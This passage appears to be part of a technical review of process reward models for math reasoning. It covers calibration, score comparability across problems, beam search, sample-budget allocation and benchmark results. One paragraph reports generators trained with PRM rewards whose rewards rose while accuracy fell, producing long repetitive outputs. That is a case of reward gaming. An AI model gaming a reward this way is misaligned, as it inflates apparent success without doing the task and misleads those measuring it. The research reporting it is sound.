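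The function does have to be strictly increasing. If it turns every score above 0.95 into 1, candidates at 0.96 and 0.99 become tied, so the search can no longer use their scores to choose between them. Such ties are common in practice. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a large fraction of steps got the maximum score of 1.0, even when a small generator was working on olympiad problems. Its system uses the ties to save time. If the search keeps $k$ candidates, the system accepts the first $k$ that score 1.0 and drops the rest, so which candidates survive can depend on the order in which they reach the PRM. Recalibration can also create ties. For example, histogram binning, one of the standard methods that Park and colleagues tested, gives all the scores in a bin the same value.

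### When the search combines several scores

The result applies to the final number that the search ranks by. The earlier example showed that subtracting 0.3 from every step score can change a ranking by product. The table compares the product with the minimum when an increasing function maps step scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.95.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
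| A, before | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| B, before | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| A, after | 0.95, 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.6 |
| B, after | 0.72, 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.72 |

B has the higher product before the change, and A has the higher product after it. B has the higher minimum both times, because the smallest step score in a solution is still the smallest after any increasing change. Rankings by the maximum or by the last step's score also stay the same under any increasing change. Rankings by the product stay the same only under some changes, such as squaring every step score, which squares the product. Rankings by the average stay the same if the change multiplies every score by the same positive number and adds a constant.

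Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, present BiRM, a model that estimates both the correctness of the steps so far, $g$, and the success probability, $h$. The search ranks prefixes by $g + \beta h$, where $\beta$ is a weight. With $\beta = 1$, a prefix with $g = 0.9$ and $h = 0.4$ scores 1.3, below the 1.4 of a prefix with 0.7 for both. Squaring only $g$ keeps the prefixes in the same order on $g$ but reverses their overall ranking, to 1.21 against 1.19, because the sum also depends on how far apart the values are.

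When a search adds up step scores, a constant offset in those scores can change how it ranks solutions of different lengths. A four-step solution with a total of 2.0 beats a six-step solution with a total of 1.8. If the PRM adds 0.2 to every step score, the totals become 2.8 and 3.0, and the longer solution wins. A negative offset would penalise the longer solution instead. Averaging the step scores removes this effect, since both averages rise by 0.2.

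Some searches deliberately include a length term in the score. *PROMISE* (2026) describes a formal proof search that subtracts 1 from a candidate's score for every subgoal still to be proved and 0.01 for every unit of proof length. An extra 100 units of length lower the score as much as one unproved subgoal.

Length offsets may also matter when a generator trains on step scores. Zhang and colleagues used the scores of an ordinary PRM and of PQM as rewards in reinforcement learning. The rewards rose while accuracy fell, and the outputs became long and repetitive, as expected if every extra step added reward. Outputs became very short when the reward was the logarithm of the scores, which makes an ordinary PRM's rewards zero or negative. But an offset per step can't explain all of these results, because outputs also became very short with a version of CRM whose rewards were positive, while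 CRM itself, whose rewards are never positive, remained stable.

### Two claims about beam search

Park and colleagues claim that beam search needs no calibration. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' argument that beam search needs a common scale for comparing entirely distinct paths.

Both claims can be true, because a PRM's error may be the same for a whole problem or vary from path to path. The table uses invented numbers for a single problem, where A1 and A2 continue one solution prefix and B1 and B2 continue another.

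| Prefix | True success probability | Score with 0.2 added to the whole problem | Score with 0.2 added to path B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B1 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| B2 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

A search that keeps two prefixes should keep A1 and A2. It still keeps them when the offset raises every score in the problem, but when the offset raises only path B's scores, it keeps B1 and A1. The search then still ranks prefixes with shared steps correctly, with A1 above A2 and B1 above B2, but it compares the two paths incorrectly.

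Park and colleagues' argument assumes that scores increase with the true success probability. The last column breaks this assumption because it raises 0.45 to 0.65 but leaves 0.50 unchanged. Zhang and colleagues are therefore right that beam search needs comparable scores on distinct paths. But those paths all belong to one problem, so beam search does not need scores that are comparable across problems.

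In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the search settings determine whether the candidates being compared share their earlier steps. The search keeps $b$ of $N$ candidates in each round and gives each survivor $N/b$ continuations. With $N = 4$ and $b = 1$, all candidates from the second round on share their earlier steps, so an offset attached to those steps cancels. With $b = 2$, the search has to compare distinct paths in every round. With $b = 4$, it keeps every candidate, and the scores matter only for choosing among the finished solutions.

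An offset that depends on depth (the number of steps so far) cancels when all the candidates in a round have the same depth. It doesn't cancel when the search compares finished solutions of different lengths, as Zhang and colleagues' search does at the end. It would also affect a search that always extends the highest-scoring prefix, whatever its depth.

*Don't Read Too Much into It* (2020) describes a similar difficulty, also within a single question, in a system that answered questions from many retrieved passages. The system built a stack of network layers for each passage and could choose which stack to extend next. It could base this choice on a calibrated probability that the passage contained the answer. But it had not been trained to make these probabilities comparable between stacks of different heights, so it learned a separate rule for choosing.

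Setlur and colleagues, in *Rewarding Progress*, object to comparing different paths by success probability, even when the probabilities are right. For example, one step might lower the success probability from 0.60 to 0.55, while a step on another path raises it from 0.30 to 0.45. Ranking by success probability keeps the first partial solution, even though its latest step did harm. Ranking by advantage, the change in success probability, keeps the second. The first is the better choice if the generator is about to finish the solution in one attempt. The second may be better if the search has many steps left and progress on that path is likely to continue. Putting scores on a common scale would not settle which of the two quantities to rank by.

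### Decisions that mix problems

Other decisions compare solutions to different problems, or treat a score as having a fixed meaning. They don't all depend on the same property of the scores.

| Decision | What the scores have to get right |
|---|---|
| Best-of-N or beam search on one problem | The order of candidates for that problem |
| One beam shared by several problems | The order of prefixes across problems, though this may be the wrong thing to rank by |
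| One cut-off for all problems | Which candidates lie above the same probability on every problem |
| Abstaining when a wrong answer has a known cost | The probability at which answering starts to pay |
| Filtering a pool for the solutions most likely to be right | The order of solutions across problems |
| Dividing a fixed number of samples among problems | The success probabilities themselves |

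A shared beam would put prefixes from several problems in one list and extend only the highest-scoring ones. Two searches of the preprint literature found no system that does this, though neither covered theorem proving or batched tree search. Papers that describe a "global" beam use the term differently. In *MASPRM* (2025), a paper on a PRM for teams of language-model agents, the global beam pools the continuations of all surviving prefixes for a single problem.

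*One Global Beam Across Many GPUs* (2026) describes a single search that is too large for one processor. If each processor kept a fixed number of candidates, it could discard one of the best overall, so the system applies one cutoff to the candidates on all processors. This makes sense when all the candidates belong to the same search. If they came from several problems, the same cutoff could remove every candidate for the hardest problem. A separate quota for each problem would prevent this.

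Some real systems use fixed cut-offs. *Thinking Short and Right Over Thinking Long* (2025) describes a system that runs several branches of reasoning for each request. At first, it drops branches that score below a low preset threshold, up to a maximum number. Once a branch finishes, its score becomes the new threshold. The preset threshold relies on a low score meaning the same thing on every request, while the later one is only used to compare branches of the same request. The paper suggests that very low scores on most branches are a sign of a hard request, but they could also come from a PRM that scores one kind of request too low.

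A fixed cut-off can still work if the scores are distorted in the same way on every problem. If a PRM outputs the square of the true probability on every problem, a cut-off of 0.64 accepts the same solutions as a cut-off of 0.8 on the true probability. If it squares the probability on only half the problems, no single cut-off is equivalent to 0.8 on all of them. A cut-off of 0.64 accepts solutions with a true probability of 0.64 on the undistorted problems, and a cut-off of 0.8 rejects solutions with a true probability below 0.89 on the distorted ones.

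Tuning the cut-off on data doesn't remove this problem. In *Give Up to Get More*, Bae (2026) used half of the problems to choose thresholds at which learned verifiers would pass 1% or 5% of incorrect solutions, then applied those thresholds to all the problems. If 5% of incorrect solutions pass overall, the rate could still be 1% on some problems and 9% on others.

When a system has to decide whether to answer at all, the cut-off follows from the costs. If a right answer gains 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, answering pays when

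$$p - 4(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when } p > 0.8 .$$

The system therefore needs a score that is calibrated around 0.8 on every kind of problem it may face. Park and colleagues say calibration is needed for abstaining and for backtracking from a prefix that is unlikely to succeed. For backtracking, the score also has to estimate success rather than validity, because a sound prefix that the system is unlikely to finish would still get a high validity score, and the system would not turn back.

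Filtering chooses solutions from a large pool, for instance to make training data. Choosing the $K$ solutions most likely to be correct maximizes the expected number of correct ones. If the PRM scores solutions to some kinds of problem too high, those problems will be overrepresented in the selection. Taking the few highest-scoring solutions to each problem avoids this, but it lets in solutions to problems where even the best attempt is probably wrong.

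### Dividing a budget of samples

When problems share a sampling budget, ranking them by score can lead to a bad decision even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose two problems, or one prefix from each, have success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The system can draw four samples in total and has a perfect selector, which picks a right answer whenever one has been sampled. A problem with success probability $p$ and $n$ samples is then solved with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.

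| Samples for the easy problem | Samples for the hard problem | Expected number solved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.56 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.76 |

A pooled search that keeps only the prefix with the higher score would give all four samples to the easy problem and solve 1.00 problems on average. An even split would solve 1.50, and the best split gives one sample to the easy problem and three to the hard one. The pooled search does worse even though its scores are exactly right, because one sample probably solves the easy problem and more samples there add little.

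The useful quantity is the gain from one more sample. The $n$-th sample on a problem makes a difference only if the first $n-1$ have failed and this one succeeds, so its marginal value is

$$(1-p)^{n-1}\,p .$$

On the easy problem, successive samples are worth 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.0009. On the hard one, they are worth 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and 0.103. The four largest values are 0.9, 0.3, 0.21 and 0.147, which add up to the 1.56 in the table. Choosing the largest remaining value each time gives the best split for any number of problems, because each problem's values fall from one sample to the next and so a later sample is never chosen before an earlier one.

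*Learning How Hard to Think* (Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) uses this rule to divide samples among a batch of queries, and Bae also derives it. Damani and colleagues print the exponent as $n$ instead of $n-1$, which doesn't match their definition of the gain from the $n$-th sample.

Ranking problems from hardest to easiest is no better as a general rule. The marginal value of the $n$th sample is highest at $p = 1/n$ and falls on both sides. The fourth sample is worth 0.0009 at $p = 0.9$, 0.105 at $p = 0.25$ and 0.0097 at $p = 0.01$. If the example gains a third problem with a success probability of 0.01 and the budget rises to six samples, the best split is two for the easy problem, four for the hard one and none for the third. That split solves 1.75 problems on average, against 1.52 for an even split. Damani and colleagues allow a budget of zero for mathematics and code, where the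 system can answer "I don't know".

Bae nevertheless found at least 13 papers, among 221 on dividing computation between inputs, that give the hardest inputs the most attempts without giving fewer to hopeless ones. One is Park and colleagues' paper on instance-adaptive scaling (IAS), which uses the estimated probability of success to set the number of samples. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may be optimistic and mention abstaining or passing the problem to a stronger model as alternatives.

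### How accurate the probabilities have to be

Since neither order gives the right split, the rule needs the probabilities as numbers. A PRM that squared both scores in the two-problem example would output 0.81 and 0.09. The ranking would be unchanged, but the rule would give each problem two samples and solve 1.50 problems on average instead of 1.56. Some errors don't change the split. If the PRM gave the hard problem 0.5 instead of 0.3, the rule would still give the easy problem one sample and the hard problem three.

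Errors close to zero can be much more harmful. If a problem is impossible but the estimate is 1%, the first sample appears to raise the chance of solving it by 0.01, and the fiftieth still appears to raise it by 0.006. On a problem with a success probability of 0.5, the seventh sample really raises the chance by 0.008. With a large budget, the rule therefore starts moving samples from solvable problems to impossible ones.

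Damani and colleagues give this explanation for a failure in their coding experiment, where half the problems had a success rate of zero. At high budgets, their method for dividing samples within a batch did worse than an even split. A second version, which grouped problems with similar predictions and gave each problem in a group the same budget, did better than the even split at every budget. The predictions came from a small network that takes the generator's internal state as input, so the experiment did not test PRMs, but a PRM that scores hopeless prefixes slightly too high would cause the same failure.

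*AdaBoN* (2025) states that splitting samples evenly among prompts gives the best worst-case result of any plan fixed in advance, which is a good reason to split evenly when nothing is known about the problems. It also shows how to do better by using some of the samples to learn about the prompts. In an example with two prompts and 50 samples, the even split has an expected total reward of 1.72. Drawing ten samples from each prompt first and then deciding how to use the other thirty raises this to 1.87.

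Language models that divide their own budgets don't always beat an even split either. In *R³-Bench*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models six problems at once with a single budget of tokens or actions. When each model had 80% of the tokens it would normally use, three of six models solved fewer problems than an even split would have. The even-split baseline was generous, because it counted a problem as solved if any of several separate runs succeeded within a sixth of the budget.

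For graded rewards, the rule places weaker requirements on the scores. Damani and colleagues also divided samples among chat prompts, giving each prompt at least one sample and rating the answers with a reward model. The gain from another sample is then the expected rise in the best reward on that prompt. Adding a constant to all of a prompt's rewards leaves this gain unchanged, so the free constant in preference training doesn't affect how samples are divided. Scale still matters, because doubling one prompt's rewards would double every gain on that prompt and shift samples towards it. In *When Does Reallocating a Sampling Budget Pay?*, Bae (2026) studied another graded objective, in neural networks that plan routes, and found that the benefit of an uneven split depended on how much the problems differed in difficulty.

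The case against ranking by success probability holds only when the system has to fix the split in advance. If a unit test or proof checker can confirm each success, the system can make one attempt at a time and drop a problem once it is solved. Bae notes that the system should then try the unsolved problem with the highest current chance of success, assuming that attempts are independent and use equal compute, and that the checker is reliable and uses none. In the example with four samples, starting with the easy problem and moving to the hard one after a success solves 1.64 problems on average, more than any fixed split. The reverse order solves 1.40. If the probabilities are uncertain, each failure should lower the estimate for that problem, so an initial ranking isn't enough. A pooled beam of unfinished prefixes can't use this method, because there is no answer to check until a solution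 is complete.

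## Measurements of calibration on easier and harder problems

Park and colleagues tested how closely PRM scores match real success rates on MATH500 and on a much harder set, the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME).

### Comparing scores with rollouts

A generator wrote eight solutions to each problem, then completed every prefix of each solution eight times. The share of those completions that reached the right answer was the estimate of the prefix's success probability. The PRM scored the same prefixes.

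Park and colleagues repeated this with six generators, including two that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Their main PRM was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had trained on solutions where rollouts and a language-model judge placed the mistake at the same step. The table gives the ECE of this PRM's scores before any recalibration, next to the share of single attempts each generator got right.

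| Generator | Solved, MATH500 | ECE, MATH500 | Solved, AIME | ECE, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 2.7% | 0.284 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 7.8% | 0.476 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 9.3% | 0.401 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 14.1% | 0.508 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 8.9% | 0.355 |

For five of the six generators, the error is larger on AIME, and for R1-Qwen-7B it is more than four times as large. Most of the error is overestimation. Park and colleagues also computed a Brier score that counts only predictions that were too high, and for every generator it makes up more than 96% of the full Brier score on AIME and between 71% and 92% on MATH500.

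The PRM gave lower scores on the harder problems, but its scores fell less than the success rate. When nearly all errors are overestimates, the average score is roughly the success rate plus the ECE. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimated average score is about 0.90 on MATH500 and 0.44 on AIME, a drop of about 0.45, while the success rate fell by 0.71. For R1-Qwen-7B, the score fell by only about 0.2 and the success rate by 0.6. These estimates are rough because they treat the share of attempts solved as the average success probability of the prefixes.

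Park and colleagues say in their abstract that PRMs overestimate success particularly when smaller models complete the solution. The MATH500 results fit this, since the ECE mostly falls as the generators get better. On AIME the order is nearly reversed. Llama-3.2-1B solves almost nothing there, but the PRM gives its prefixes an average of only about 0.24. The PRM gives R1-Qwen-7B's solutions an average of about 0.65, although six out of seven fail.

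Park and colleagues also report an ECE that weights all bins equally. On AIME, it is 0.492 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.368 for R1-Qwen-7B. So Llama-3.2-1B rarely gets a high score on AIME, but when it does, the score is almost always wrong.

### The same score with different success rates

A higher ECE on AIME doesn't prove that a given score means something different there. Suppose scores mean the same thing on every problem, with those near 1 accurate and those near 0.5 much too high. A dataset with more scores near 0.5 would still have a higher ECE.

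Another result from the same paper rules this out for one kind of prefix, the problem with no steps written yet. Park and colleagues used the PRM's score for this prefix to decide how many solutions to sample, aiming for a 99% chance that at least one would be right. Their rule samples a single solution only if the score is at least 0.99. With the uncalibrated PRM, it sampled an average of 1.04 solutions per problem on MATH500 and 1.25 on AIME, so at least 96% of the MATH500 problems and 75% of the AIME problems must have had a score of 0.99 or more.

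Together with the success rates in the table, this puts bounds on how often Qwen2.5-7B was right on problems that scored at least 0.99. It got at least 79% of its attempts right on those from MATH500 and at most 12% on those from AIME.

Scoring the bare problem also isolates the effect of the generator, because all six generators start from the same text and the PRM gives them the same score. On the MATH500 problems with a score of at least 0.99, Llama-3.2-1B got at most 24% of its attempts right, while Qwen2.5-7B got at least 79% right. Park and colleagues find such errors unsurprising, because success depends on the model and the inference method, and the PRM receives neither as input. The ECEs in the table isolate the generator's effect less well, because each generator completed prefixes it had written itself.

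However, an empty solution is an unusual thing to score, because PRMs learn from labels on steps and an empty solution has none. The result is a strong counterexample to a common scale across problems, but it doesn't show how much the success rates differ between two half-finished solutions that both score 0.8.

### How much the measurements can support

Eight rollouts give a coarse estimate of a success probability $p$. The standard error is

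$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{8}} ,$$

which reaches 0.18 at $p = 0.5$. A prefix that succeeds 5% of the time will show no successes at all in two cases out of three. This matters for anyone who wants to know about a particular prefix. It matters much less for the averages. The noise adds at most 0.03 to a Brier score, and the uncalibrated Brier score on AIME was 0.29 for Qwen2.5-7B. It also largely cancels in the ECE, which compares averages within bins.

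The small number of AIME problems is a bigger limitation, because prefixes from the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. But even if each problem counts as a single observation, with an average overestimate anywhere between 0 and 1, the standard error of the AIME figures is only about 0.06, which is too small to explain a rise from 0.098 to 0.355.

Averaging over a dataset can also hide miscalibration, because scores that are too low on easy problems can cancel scores that are too high on hard ones. MATH500 problems have difficulty levels from 1 to 5, so one could measure calibration at each level. Park and colleagues report accuracy and numbers of samples by level, but not calibration error.

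Park and colleagues treat MATH500 as similar to the data their PRMs were trained on and AIME as outside it, so the two datasets differ in more than difficulty. A PRM might score AIME solutions too high because the problems are hard or because they are unfamiliar, and comparing the two datasets cannot separate these explanations.

### Scoring a judge of validity as a forecaster

Park and colleagues count any gap between a step's score and the probability of success as an error, but their main PRM was trained on labels that mark where mistakes occur. Its scores should therefore be closer to the probability that a step is valid than to the probability of success, and a perfect judge of validity would also do badly on their test.

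In the two invented five-step problems from earlier, a perfect judge of validity gives a score of 1 after every step of a solution without mistakes. The average success probability over the five steps is 0.96 on the easy problem and 0.67 on the hard one. Measured against those probabilities, the judge would have an ECE of 0.04 on the easy problem and 0.33 on the hard one, although it makes no errors about validity. If scores measure validity, even a score of 0.99 for a problem with no solution steps yet is reasonable, because a solution with no steps contains no mistakes.

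So part of what Park and colleagues call overconfidence is a mismatch between what the PRM learned to estimate and what they compared it with. The distinction doesn't matter for a system that sets budgets by expected success, because a score of 0.99 is misleading either way, but it does affect the choice of remedy. If a PRM already scores validity accurately, improving those scores won't fix the problem, and the system needs a forecast of how the remaining steps will go.

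Comparing calibration at different points in a solution would help show how much of the error comes from the gap between validity and success. That gap should shrink as fewer steps remain, so errors that persist in finished solutions would be real mistakes about correctness. Park and colleagues pool their results across all step positions.

Their appendix covers two other PRMs. Wang and colleagues' Math-Shepherd model also tends to score too high, as one would expect because it learned from hard rollout labels, which count a step as good if even one of eight rollouts succeeds. ReasonEval was already fairly well calibrated but was poor at choosing between solutions. When it picked the best of 64 solutions by R1-Llama-8B on MATH500, accuracy was 53.0%, below the generator's 67.3% with single attempts. The badly calibrated Qwen PRM raised accuracy to 82.4%.

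### One cut-off for four levels of difficulty

Human labels are needed to test whether scores indicate the same thing about a step's validity on easier and harder problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the first wrong step, if there was one, in 3,400 solutions by twelve generators. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school level), MATH, and the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

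The labels also show that a solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right final answer. Among solutions with a right final answer, 3.5% contained a mistake on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. A PRM that perfectly predicted whether the final answer was right would therefore pass many flawed solutions to the hardest problems.

To test a PRM, the first step that scores below a cut-off is taken as its predicted mistake. If no step falls below the cut-off, the PRM has judged the solution error-free. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the PRM finds the exact first mistake, and the share of error-free solutions that it passes. Some PRMs label each step and need no tuned cut-off. Two PRMs from the company Skywork output a number instead, so Zheng and colleagues chose the cut-off with the best F1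 on GSM8K and applied it to all four datasets.

With that cut-off, the larger Skywork model had an F1 of 70.8 on GSM8K, 53.6 on MATH, 22.9 on OlympiadBench and 21.0 on Omni-MATH. Part of this decline could be because the cut-off doesn't transfer to harder problems. But F1 also fell when Zheng and colleagues used no cut-off and asked ordinary language models to name the first wrong step. The F1 of OpenAI's GPT-4o dropped from 79.2 on GSM8K to 53.5 on Omni-MATH. The Skywork model's scores for right and wrong steps may also overlap more on hard problems, which would lower its F1 at any cut-off.

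F1 is also a weak test of whether a cut-off keeps its meaning. If a PRM locates 20% of the mistakes and passes 50% of the error-free solutions, its F1 is 28.6. A much stricter cut-off that changes these accuracies to 25% and 33% gives an F1 of 28.4, so one has to look at the two accuracies separately.

In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of PRM on two base models. For the PRMs that output a plain number, they chose the cut-off with the best F1 on the MATH part of ProcessBench. The cut-offs depended on both the method and the base model. For an implicit PRM, the best cut-off was 0.5 on a Qwen model and 0.4 on a Llama model. For OmegaPRM, which learns from soft labels collected by a tree search, it was 0.4 on Qwen and 0.2 on Llama. For Li and Li's PQM, it was 0.2 on both.

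Each cell below gives the percentage of first mistakes located, followed by the percentage of error-free solutions passed. The last row shows a PRM trained on Wang and colleagues' hard labels. This PRM assigns each step the more probable label.

| PRM | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQM on Llama | 21.3 / 90.7 | 26.3 / 70.7 | 14.2 / 34.8 | 20.0 / 46.1 |
| PQM on Qwen | 39.1 / 96.4 | 29.3 / 87.9 | 17.7 / 73.2 | 14.8 / 71.4 |
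| OmegaPRM on Qwen | 41.1 / 49.2 | 29.1 / 51.0 | 15.0 / 49.0 | 11.5 / 46.1 |
| Hard-label PRM on Qwen | 42.5 / 97.4 | 18.5 / 96.3 | 6.8 / 93.8 | 4.2 / 91.3 |

Some decline is expected even if scores keep their meaning, because solutions to harder problems are longer and every step is another chance of a false alarm. Error-free solutions average 5.1 steps on GSM8K and 8.7 on OlympiadBench. PQM on Llama passed 90.7% of them on GSM8K, which corresponds to passing 98.1% of steps if each step passes independently. At that rate, it should have passed

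$$0.981^{8.7} \approx 0.85$$

of the error-free solutions on OlympiadBench. It passed 34.8%, which corresponds to 88.6% of steps. A valid step was therefore about six times as likely to fall below the same cut-off on OlympiadBench as on GSM8K.

OmegaPRM on Qwen shows a small change in the opposite direction. It passed about half of the error-free solutions on both datasets, which corresponds to passing 87% of steps on GSM8K and 92% on OlympiadBench. The hard-label PRM passed nearly all error-free solutions on every dataset but located only a tenth as many mistakes on Omni-MATH as on GSM8K. Since it rarely flagged correct steps, most of the mistakes it missed on hard problems probably scored above its cut-off. No single correction for difficulty would work for all of these PRMs.

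The training labels explain part of the decline. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K, the human-labelled dataset, starting from the same Qwen model that Jia and colleagues used. Its F1 fell from 68.2 on GSM8K to 44.3 on Omni-MATH, while the F1 of Jia and colleagues' hard-label PRM fell from 59.2 to 8.1. Zheng and colleagues criticize rollout labels because they depend on the model that writes the rollouts and credit flawed solutions that happen to reach the right answer. On ProcessBench, PRMs that learned to predict success have to judge validity, which is the reverse of the mismatch in Park and colleagues' test.

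The human labels are less certain on hard problems too. The first three experts agreed on 66.7% of the flawed GSM8K solutions but on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Zheng and colleagues brought in up to two more experts when the first three disagreed, and discarded about 30% of all solutions. Some of the PRMs' apparent misses may therefore be cases that the experts could have labeled differently.

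### Cut-offs for other models, subjects and domains

A cut-off that suits one PRM is a poor guide to the right cut-off for another. In *FreePRM* (2025), which trains a PRM without step labels, the best cut-off on ProcessBench was 0.9, and raising the cut-off lowered the share of error-free solutions that passed. For each model, Nikulkov used GSM8K to choose the best combination of a cut-off and a quantity to apply it to. One option was the change in score from the end of one step to the end of the next. Taking this difference cancels any constant that the model adds to all its scores on a problem, so a cut-off on the difference can transfer between problems even when one on the raw score doesn't. Another option converted the scores to a range from 0 to 1 before subtracting, so the constant no longer cancels.

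There is also some evidence that a fixed threshold can track difficulty. *Skill-Targeted Adaptive Training* (2025) uses a PRM with fixed thresholds to find questions that are hard for a given language model. The share of questions it flagged in each branch of mathematics, such as geometry or algebra, closely mirrored the model's accuracy in that branch, even though the method had no access to the correct answers. The scores were therefore comparable enough to tell hard subjects from easy ones.

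That is a less demanding test than comparing individual problems, because the subjects all belong to one dataset, MATH, and errors on single questions can cancel within a subject. The thresholds identified difficult questions with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.92, so 30% of the questions they flagged were false alarms by that measure. A rule with this error rate could be good enough for choosing training questions but still be a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right.

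Good results in one domain do not guarantee that scores will work in another. *MedPRMBench* (2026) trained three PRMs on the same medical reasoning data and did not choose any threshold on the test set. On held-out medical solutions, all three scored between 86.4 and 87.2 on the benchmark's own measure. The Llama-based PRM scored highest there, but it had an F1 of only 25.2 on ProcessBench and was the weakest of the three outside medicine.

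Ranking can carry over to a new domain more easily than calibration. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) used a PRM trained on mathematics to choose among programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the generator alone solved 14.2%. Choosing with the mathematics PRM raised this to 22.6%, while a PRM trained on code raised it to 18.7%. Each choice was between programs for the same problem, so these gains don't show that scores share a scale across problems.

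## Controlled comparisons of reward models in pooled ranking and beam search

Different teams trained the PRMs in those tests, using different labels and base models, so the results can't show how much the training objective alone affects comparability. Zhang and colleagues, who designed CRM, came closer to a controlled experiment by training five kinds of reward model on the same data. They tested the models on a pooled ranking of answers to many questions, on best-of-N and on beam search.

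### Five reward models with the same training data

One of the five is an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether the final answer is right. The others are an ordinary PRM that classifies steps, Li and Li's PQM, an implicit PRM, and CRM. Zhang and colleagues re-implemented the four competing methods instead of downloading trained models. In each comparison, they trained all five from the same language model (the backbone) on Wang and colleagues' Math-Shepherd data. For best-of-N, all five scored solutions from the same generator, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

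The one remaining difference is how the models score a whole solution. The ordinary PRM, PQM and the implicit PRM take the lowest step score, while CRM multiplies its step probabilities to get $S(T)$. A gap between CRM and the ordinary PRM could therefore come from the loss or from the multiplication. The comparison lacks a control that multiplies the ordinary PRM's step scores. Such a control would be very close to CRM, since the two losses differ so little.

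Multiplying the step scores could also improve a pooled ranking even when the scores contain no information. The product shrinks as a solution gets longer, so if long solutions are wrong more often, multiplying moves wrong solutions down the list.

### Ranking the answers to all questions together

Only one of the experiments compares solutions to different problems. Zhang and colleagues pooled the responses to all questions, ranked them by score and computed the AUPRC. They report results for three of the five models on MATH500 and GSM-Plus, a robustness test built from grade-school problems.

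| Reward model | AUPRC, GSM-Plus | AUPRC, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 0.845 | 0.781 |
| PQM | 0.799 | 0.776 |
| CRM | 0.850 | 0.801 |

CRM performs best on both datasets and PQM worst, which fits the theory that PQM's loss only loosely fixes a scale across problems. But the gaps vary a lot in size. PQM trails the ordinary PRM by 0.046 on GSM-Plus but only 0.005 on MATH500, while CRM leads the ordinary PRM by only 0.005 on GSM-Plus and by 0.020 on MATH500. The results include no error margins or random-ordering baseline. The test also omits the implicit PRM, so it provides no evidence for the claim that the implicit PRM's scores can't be compared across samples.

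Zhang and colleagues attribute CRM's lead to its scores meaning the same thing on every problem. A high AUPRC does not guarantee that a reward model has this property or that it is useful for search.

Take two problems, with ten solutions to each. The generator solves the easy one 90% of the time and the hard one 10% of the time, so there are nine right solutions to the first and one to the second. Suppose a reward model ignores the solutions and returns the problem's success rate, 0.9 or 0.1. These scores are perfectly calibrated, on each problem separately as well as overall, and their Brier score is only 0.09. In the pooled ranking, the ten solutions at 0.9 come first, with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.9. Adding the other ten brings the recall to 1 and the precision down to 0.5. If tied solutions enter the list together, the AUPRC is

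$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86 ,$$

compared with about 0.5 for a random ordering. Yet the scores can't help anyone choose between two answers to the same problem. Best-of-N would pick a right answer to the easy problem 90% of the time and to the hard problem 10% of the time, exactly as often as a random choice.

The table compares these scores with two other invented sets for the same twenty solutions.

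| Scores | Easy, right | Easy, wrong | Hard, right | Hard, wrong | AUPRC | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the problem | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.86 | No better than chance |
| Correct order within each problem only | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.57 | Always picks a right solution if there is one |
| Correct order overall | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.00 | Always picks a right solution if there is one |

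The top row has a higher AUPRC than the middle row, although its scores are useless for best-of-N and the middle row's are ideal. The bottom row has a perfect AUPRC, but a cut-off of 0.8 would accept every correct solution to the easy problem and reject the correct solution to the hard one. So even a perfect pooled ranking doesn't guarantee that a score of 0.8 means the same thing on both problems.

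Pooled rankings depend so little on choices within a problem because few of the comparisons in them are of that kind. Consider every pair made up of one right and one wrong solution. With the same number of solutions to each of $K$ problems, and a share $p_i$ of right solutions to problem $i$, the proportion of pairs that come from a single problem is

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\left(\sum_i p_i\right)\left(\sum_i (1-p_i)\right)} \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} .$$

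The share of pairs that come from the same problem is 18% in the example and at most 0.2% on MATH500, which has 500 problems. AUPRC doesn't count correctly ordered pairs, but it depends on the same list, so on MATH500 it almost entirely tests ranking across problems. This makes it a sensible measure for filtering a large pool for right solutions, where knowing which problems are easy helps.

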